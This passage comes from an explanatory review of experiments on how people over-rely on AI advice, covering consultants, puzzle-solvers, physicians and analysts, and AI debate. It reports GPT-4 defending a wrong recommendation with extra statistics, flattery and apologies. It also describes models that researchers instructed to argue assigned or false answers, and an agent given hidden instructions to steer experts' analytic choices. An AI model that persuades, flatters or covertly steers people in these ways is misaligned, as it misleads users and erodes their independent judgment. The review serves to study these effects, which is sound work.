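The size of the fall doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. It does show that skilled people doing a familiar kind of task will sometimes accept a worse answer than they could have reached alone. But even in the worst-performing group, 60% chose the right brand although GPT-4 pointed towards the wrong one.

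### Better ratings for wrong answers

AI made the consultants' recommendations less accurate but raised their ratings, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Business students and BCG consultants who were not in the experiment graded the writing for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness, without knowing which brand was correct. Wrong recommendations from consultants with AI scored roughly 7, higher than the 6.0 average for right ones from consultants without it.

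Nobody had asked the graders to judge whether the choice of brand was correct, so they were not necessarily fooled. The comparison among wrong answers is also a little unfair, because only about 20 consultants went wrong without AI, and they may have been weaker writers than the 85 who went wrong with it, some of whom would have solved the case alone. But the result is a clear warning to a manager who reads only the finished memo, because a memo written with AI may be easier to follow and more likely to be wrong.

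The other 385 consultants in the study did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with AI worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their answers 30% to 34% higher. Consultants in the bottom half on an earlier test gained the most, the reverse of the pattern among Kenyan business owners. One possible reason is that consultants could use GPT-4's draft of a press release as it stood, whereas a shop owner given a list of 24 ways to run the shop still had to choose among them.

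These shoe tasks had no right answers, so the gain was measured entirely by ratings. Dell'Acqua and colleagues brought in design students with footwear experience to grade the work again. The gain was slightly larger than the original when the students graded all 18 tasks, but only 12% to 14% when they graded shoe ideas one at a time for creativity, ignoring spelling and grammar. The smaller figure covers a single question, but it suggests that presentation accounted for part of the original gain. Neither set of grades measures whether customers would buy the shoes.

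### Arguing with the model, and newer models

Questioning the model about its answer did not reliably expose the mistake. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a follow-up on 72 BCG consultants who had challenged GPT-4's output on a case about a clothing company's brands. Across 4,339 prompts, the researchers found that GPT-4 tended to defend its first recommendation. It first added more statistics, then apologies and flattery, and then a wider mix of arguments, while keeping the same conclusion. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds as a result, and a model defending a correct answer might produce much the same text. Still, a consultant checking the brand recommendation would have learned more by rereading the interviews than by asking GPT-4 if it was sure.

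The Kenyan and BCG studies used the 2023 version of GPT-4, although their journal versions appeared in 2026. The executives' version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can succeed at a task earlier models failed, and a current one might well find the clue in the interviews. The 60% and 70.6% figures are therefore poor guides to how consultants would do on that case today. To test whether people still accept a model's wrong answers, researchers would need a new case that current models get wrong.

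The Kenyan result may depend less on the model's ability than on the information it had about each business. The adviser had only what owners typed into WhatsApp, and a better model with the same few messages would still have little basis for choosing suggestions that suited the business. Otis and colleagues propose giving such tools the owner's accounts and details of local competitors. That could help most with price cuts, because a tool with the shop's margins could calculate how many extra sales would make up for a discount.

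## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

The BCG researchers had to adjust their business case until GPT-4 got it wrong. Other researchers tell a chatbot which answer to give, or choose questions it can't answer. They do this to distinguish justified trust from overreliance. If a chatbot answers every question correctly, a user who checks each answer and a user who copies without reading will both get full marks.

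Researchers need two numbers to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls them the hit rate (how often people follow right advice) and the false alarm rate (how often they follow wrong advice). Someone who follows 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice is good at telling them apart, but someone who follows 90% of both is not, even if the AI is accurate enough to justify following it that often.

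A model's natural errors give a misleading false alarm rate, because models tend to go wrong on questions that people also find hard. The Madrid doctors, for instance, often made the same mistakes as the tool even when they hadn't seen its suggestions. Choosing at random which questions get a wrong answer removes this problem.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 participants in all. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

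In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven puzzles each. About a third worked alone. The rest had the option of using a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden prompts made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answer | Chatbot gives wrong answer |
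|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Opened the chatbot | | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening it | | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The accuracy figures include the many puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who used it was larger. In the second experiment, participants who had no time limit and used the chatbot at least twice were right 80.0% of the time when it gave correct answers and 20.4% of the time when it gave wrong ones.

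Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates it, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having followed it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this weakness in measures based on agreement, and notes that some researchers instead count how often people change a first answer to match the AI's. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it is relative to people who had no chatbot.

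Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who had access to it were right only about 51% of the time. They were overconfident by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

### When following the AI makes sense

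One objection is that following a usually reliable system is reasonable even if it sometimes leads people into error, because they will be right the rest of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of their work by Wharton Executive Education, part of their own business school, makes the same point. The mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* also shows that leaning towards acceptance can be beneficial when the AI is more accurate than the person.

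The results of the first experiment show how reliable the chatbot would have to be. If it is right on a share $p$ of the puzzles, people with access to it break even with people working alone when:

$$71.0p + 31.5(1-p) = 45.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{45.8-31.5}{71.0-31.5} \approx 36\%$$

(The rounded changes in accuracy in Shaw and Nave's abstract, up 25 points and down 15, put the break-even level at 38%.) When the chatbot's accuracy is above the break-even level, access raises people's accuracy on average, as it did even in this experiment, where the chatbot was set up to be wrong about half the time. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the same formula would give people with access an accuracy of 69%, or 23 points more than people working alone. They would still be far less accurate than the chatbot, largely because they didn't open it on almost half of the puzzles. With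 a chatbot that good, people would miss more right answers through underreliance than through overreliance.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a 95% reliable chatbot as they treated this one. If they checked it less, they would do worse than 31.5% on the puzzles it got wrong. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a confident wrong answer does more damage than a hesitant one, as it might in medicine, the chatbot would have to be more reliable for access to be worthwhile.

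The objection therefore justifies using a good chatbot, but it doesn't show that people used this one well, because they barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and that users follow right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Then 8.7% of the answers they accept will still be wrong, so their scrutiny reduces the risk only slightly. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and they followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, even though a user can check an answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball with one line of arithmetic.

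Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two issues. They call it reliance loss when people follow the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss when they follow it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them:

| What the person does | Right answers |
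|---|---|
| Follows the AI on 80 questions picked at random | 68 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Follows the AI only when it is right | 100 |

The people in the first and last rows follow the AI equally often, so the entire 32-point gap between their scores is discrimination loss. Making the first person more suspicious of the AI in general would lower their score. They would gain 12 points by trusting it more. Learning to check its answers would gain them up to 32, provided the questions contain enough information to show whether the AI is right.

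Guo and colleagues also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, which includes every wrong answer a person accepts, even if the person had good reason to expect it to be right. This definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. In several experiments, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they followed it too little, but the number of wrong answers they accepted suggested they followed it too much.

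### Questions that the chatbot can't answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, made up answers and was almost always wrong.

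The share of "I don't know" and blank responses fell most in one experiment, from 44% without the chatbot to 3% with it. In the other four, with no money at stake, it fell from 17–36% to 1–6%. One of these four displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do, and the share still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

Across the experiments, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants' average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a 100-point scale. Their confidence was close to their accuracy of 28% without AI, but about 66 points above their accuracy with it.

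Marcoccia and colleagues argue, only partly convincingly, that this cannot be called sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that it was wrong, and chatbots can answer many questions about films. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, these newer models were often right on all but the hardest one. If people used such a model, fewer "I don't know" responses could be an improvement, because they would have an answer worth giving. The experiments did not test how people respond to advice that is usually correct.

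The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse. About two-thirds of the right answers disappeared, and these must have been lost by people who would otherwise have answered correctly, since anyone who would have said "I don't know" had no right answer to lose. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, but others were probably real memories that people abandoned because the chatbot contradicted them.

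### Advisers with a record of mistakes

Participants in the film experiments never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to discover that the chatbot was unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can find out. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

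The first four conversations established the model's track record. It was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others, and some experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time. Some students were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others were not. In the fifth conversation the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

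| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one the student was most confidently right about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

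The researchers estimate that about 40% of students in the first experiment would have switched answers by chance, because they had so little confidence in their first answer. In the third experiment, the estimate is only about 3%, because students were on average 95% sure of their first answers, which were correct.

A bad record made the model much less persuasive with feedback, but made no clear difference without it (the 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance). The third row also shows a drawback of learning to trust a good adviser. After four correct answers, the model persuaded 67% of students to give up a right answer that they had been very sure of.

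Students had some ability to spot false arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the model persuaded 83% of the students it disagreed with when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims did not become more wary of the model. People were also worse at telling true arguments from false ones when they were unsure of their first answer, which is when they most need advice. At 50% confidence, true and false arguments persuaded them about equally well, while at 90% the true ones had an advantage of about 17 points. Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that even physicians who had been right unaided resisted wrong advice only 64.6% of the time.

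A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time for GPT-5 and 65% for humans, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

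The human advisers had no special expertise, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. They also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One, for example, claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The result therefore doesn't show that people trust a machine more than a person with the same knowledge. A fairer comparison would use experts, such as physics teachers.

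All four experiments probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are, because the researchers told the model to be as convincing as possible. An ordinary chatbot may also express doubt about a wrong answer or correct itself when the user objects. Participants also earned nothing for being right.

### Payment, feedback and warnings

Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together in their third experiment, with 450 people online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and saw after each puzzle whether they had been right.

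| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when its answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when its answer was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Reliability at which access breaks even | 31% | 53% |

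The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that participants followed grew from about 8 points to about 35. They followed slightly more of the right advice than before, so they had not simply become more suspicious. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people can learn to tell good advice from bad.

Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points among people given payment and feedback, compared with 12 points among the others, because the more motivated people were more likely to be right without it. For the same reason, the chatbot had to be right more often before it improved their accuracy. When it was right half the time, they scored 63.3%, about the same as the 64.2% they scored without it. The figures for accuracy without the chatbot are less certain than the rest because each person attempted only one puzzle that way.

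Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy but gave them no feedback. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Payment raised accuracy among people with the chatbot from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27–33% that paid participants reached without it. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment rule before every question, "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8% among those with the chatbot, compared with 41% among paid participants without it. The percentages from that experiment imply that the average paid participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the chatbot and 3 cents without it.

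Payment alone thus seems to help less than payment with feedback, and feedback alone made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But differences between the tasks could also explain this pattern, because trying harder can help people solve a puzzle but can't help them recall the colour of a turtle they never noticed. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get feedback within seconds. A patient may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a shop owner may never find out whether a discount caused a bad month.

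*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Such warnings may also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct advice.

In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw suggested that people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking should form an answer first and then use the AI to challenge it. His experiments with Nave did not test this. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all wrote down an answer and a confidence rating before they talked to the model, and many still gave up right answers they had been almost certain of. Answering first is clearly not enough by itself, but it may still help, since those experiments had no comparison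 group that went straight to the model.

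## Written explanations, structured analyses and two-sided debate

GPT-4.5 talked students out of right answers because Jones and colleagues had told it which side to argue. An ordinary chatbot isn't told which side to argue, but it also gives reasons for its answers, including the wrong ones. Those reasons could help users judge the advice by giving them facts and steps to check, or they could just make it more convincing. Explanations that help users judge should raise their confidence in right advice and lower it in wrong advice, while explanations that only persuade will raise their confidence in both.

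### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran this test with 301 people. Each participant read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were trivia or difficult multiple-choice items, so most participants had to judge the answer from what the model had written.

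Users normally don't see the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer. Researchers measured how well these hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hidden probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' normal explanations scored only about 0.6, so most of the information in the probabilities didn't reach them.

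In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how certain its wording was. Participants had the most confidence in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), less in answers with short ones, and the least in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (AUC 0.57).

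The wording was more useful. When "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's hidden probability, participants' calibration and resolution both improved. This estimate uses only the cases where the two happened to match, so no participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout. Participants' answers did not become more accurate, because they had little knowledge to fall back on. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer.

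Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of that error is weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

### Choosing which analysis to show

Breaking a decision into parts might help people more than explaining it in a block of prose. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model recommended an answer and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then commented on each feature of the case, such as the person's education or the seriousness of the charge. It had no access to the statistical model's workings, so its comments were plausible justifications rather than an account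 of how the model reached its answer.

In the first experiment, 284 people saw the recommendation with no comments, all the comments at once, or one comment at a time. The comments did not significantly affect accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Each group had only 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers then built an algorithm to choose the comments:

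1. It predicts what a person would decide unaided and combines this with the statistical model's recommendation to get a "target" answer, which tends to be more accurate than either.
2. It uses data from earlier participants to estimate which comment would do most to move the person towards the target.
3. It shows that comment, records whether the person agrees with it, and chooses again. It stops when no remaining comment is likely to help.

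In a new experiment with 844 people, this selection reduced overreliance on both tasks. People were also more accurate than with comments in random order, although they read fewer comments (about three per case instead of five on the income task). Compared with the recommendation alone, accuracy improved significantly on the income task but not on the reoffending task.

The selected comments steered people towards the algorithm's target answer. On the income task, 64% of the comments shown supported the recommendation when it matched the target, compared with 11% when it didn't. Participants made better decisions because the algorithm already had a better answer, so the result is weak evidence that they became better at judging advice. No participants saw the target answer itself, though seeing it might have helped as much as the comments did. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use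 the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about a particular group.

### Explanations that reassure

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on LLM readers instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error would fall into, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

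| What the LLM readers saw | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and its inputs | 35.8% | 3.14 | 3.46 |
| The same, plus each input's influence and the forecasting model's past accuracy | 41.7% | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| The same, plus a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.94 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Mean confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, but most of that rise came from the added numbers, before the readers saw any prose. Confidence tracked accuracy better in the condition with the most information, but only because the readers had been more confident when they were wrong in the condition with the least. Even with the most information, they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence didn't help show which answers to trust.

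In a second experiment, some readers got an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the mismatched one and 3.95 with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content, but these differences are small and the effect of the mismatched text was borderline significant (p = 0.051).

In their last experiment, the researchers found a more serious problem. They corrupted the inputs, for example by making winter electricity use implausibly low, and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations had presented the corrupted figures as if they made sense. With normal inputs, the readers also raised fewer false alarms when they had an explanation, so the explanations seem to have made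 them more willing to accept forecasts in general. Human readers might react differently.

### True statements that mislead

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The models' answers were right 65% of the time, so the aided participants were still less accurate than the AI alone.

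Analyses by GPT-5.1 led participants to correct a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and to abandon a right one in 2.4%. For the worst of the small models, the figures were 15.1% and 6.6%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro led no participants to abandon a right answer, but with roughly a hundred answers per model, its true rate could still be around 3%.

Some of the harm came from true statements. One participant had correctly answered a question about how cervical cancer develops, then read in the analysis that the virus responsible inserts itself into human DNA, "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". That phrase made the participant think of option B, which was wrong, and switch to it. Another question was about a patient with earwax who could hear well. A participant read in the analysis that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and gave up the right answer for fear of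 missing the hearing loss.

Participants who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong, and 5.6% of the time even when it was right, so wrong advice can't explain all of these switches. But the study had no group that reconsidered without an analysis, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts. The researchers also revealed the correct answers before asking participants why they had switched, which may have influenced the reasons they gave.

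### Two models arguing opposite sides

An explanation usually gives only one side. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers developed debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

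*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported an early success for debate, using questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion. Part of this gain probably came from judges learning what the text contained. The debate study also found that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making a lone consultant more persuasive made them less accurate.

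But people often have opinions before they hear any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

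| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

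*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a newer test on obscure scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started below 50% and random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Based on the percentages, the groups also appear to have had only about 92 and 80 judges, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point gap in final accuracy. Panels of judges who combined their answers by weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

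### Debate compared with following the model

Beating a consultant that is wrong half the time is a low bar for a decision aid. An ordinary chatbot argues for whichever answer it rates as most likely, and is usually right more often than that. The detailed results from Rahman and colleagues show how good a consultant would have to be to match debate. Judges ended up 83.9% accurate when the consultant was right and 37.4% accurate when it was wrong. If it is right on a share $p$ of the claims, the two methods break even when:

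$$83.9p + 37.4(1-p) = 70.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{70.1-37.4}{83.9-37.4} \approx 70\%$$

Above that level, the consultant would be the better aid if people treated it the same way. Someone who simply copied its answers would also do better than the judges did after debate.

For the obscure scientific topics, the comparison is even less favourable to debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% of those questions right before they read any debate, so anyone who accepted either model's answer would have done far better than the human judges. Reading the debates then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The comparison weakens the case for using debate to answer a question when an honest and more knowledgeable model is available. Debate may still be useful for supervising AI, because a supervisor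 can't safely follow a model that might be deceiving them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared people with the model they were consulting. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants read an argument for each answer before they talked to the chatbot.

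Participants were right 73% of the time with the two arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the chatbot. The arguments did seem to help on questions that the chatbot got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and each person had only one such question. A more reliable model would also leave fewer questions on which a second argument could help. People who read the arguments had less confidence in the chatbot's answers, most of which were right, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329).

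### Checking the model's claims

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and argument, then did about 20 minutes of research per question. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% |
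| The same, plus a list of points to check | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

The list didn't help, perhaps because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms that GPT-4 translated the first half of a sentence correctly may become surer of its translation of the second half. Bonuses of $15 per right answer in the later part of the study did not prevent this increase in confidence.

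Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. The aided scores were much closer together, mostly near GPT-4's own 75%. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4's answers lowering the best researchers' scores and raising those of the worst, but ten people are too few to prove much.

### When structure helped

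Debate helped judges who knew little about the question and would otherwise have heard only one side from an unreliable source. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people see which answers to doubt. Showing people selected comments helped when an algorithm already had a better answer to steer them towards. Longer explanations, a full set of comments and a list of points to check had no clear benefit.

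The benefit of these methods also depends on what the judge and the models each know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat a judge's direct answer unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. It also cites a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot were more accurate than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and followed the chatbot when they didn't. This approach helps less as models improve, because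 there are fewer questions on which the person knows better.

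## Expert decisions that have no single right answer

The tests of explanations and debates used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong one. Much expert work has no such answers. An economist who evaluates a training scheme, for example, can measure its effect on wages or on employment, and either choice is defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions.

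Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, point out that the concepts of overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance all assume there is a right answer. If an economist takes an agent's advice to measure wages, nobody can say whether the decision was right or wrong. How often the economist and the agent agree is also a weak measure of reliance, because the economist might have chosen wages without the advice.

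Researchers can instead measure how far the advice moves the decision. They flip a coin for each expert to decide which of two options, A or B, the agent will favour. The coin has nothing to do with the merits of the options or the expert's own views, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the agent:

$$\text{flip rate} = P(\text{expert chooses A} \mid \text{agent favours A}) - P(\text{expert chooses A} \mid \text{agent favours B})$$

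Suppose 90% of economists choose wages when the agent favours wages, and 20% do so when it favours employment. The flip rate is then 70 percentage points. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, 20% would choose wages whatever it favoured, 10% would choose employment whatever it favoured, and the other 70% would choose whichever option the coin had assigned to the agent. The flip rate measures the agent's influence, but it can't show whether the advice improved the decision.

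### A trial with 50 analysts

Herdağdelen and colleagues ran such a trial at Anthropic, using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8. Their 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what.

Each analyst received data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. About 40% of members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board did not define productivity, and the analysts had to make three other choices of method as well. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, gives the results for each:

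| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

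The first decision can determine whether the advice appears to help. Suppose a farm takes the cooperative's advice, spends 10% more and harvests 8% more. Its yield per hectare rises by 8%, well above the board's threshold, but its yield per unit of cost falls by about 2%. The first measure makes sense if members are short of land, and the second if they are short of money.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat this leaning as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision and make the strongest case that the data allowed. The agent was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against the leaning. The analysts didn't know about the leaning or the instructions.

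Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts followed the agent's leaning 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The flip rate was 72 points (95% interval 60 to 83), which is consistent with the 86%. If the agent determined 72% of the decisions, the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless. The coin flip that set the agent's leaning would have matched half of those, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

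KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, says that on 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion by then. The 38 cases in which the analyst had already stated a preference are more revealing. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, a gap the researchers estimate at 53 points.

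IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how easily people were influenced. But with only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience of this work, and all of them were new to the cooperative's field.

The average effect is much more secure, because it is large and rests on random assignment. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, a flaw that seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because it comes from one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the stakes were low and the subject fairly neutral,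 and suggests that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

### The effect on the final recommendation

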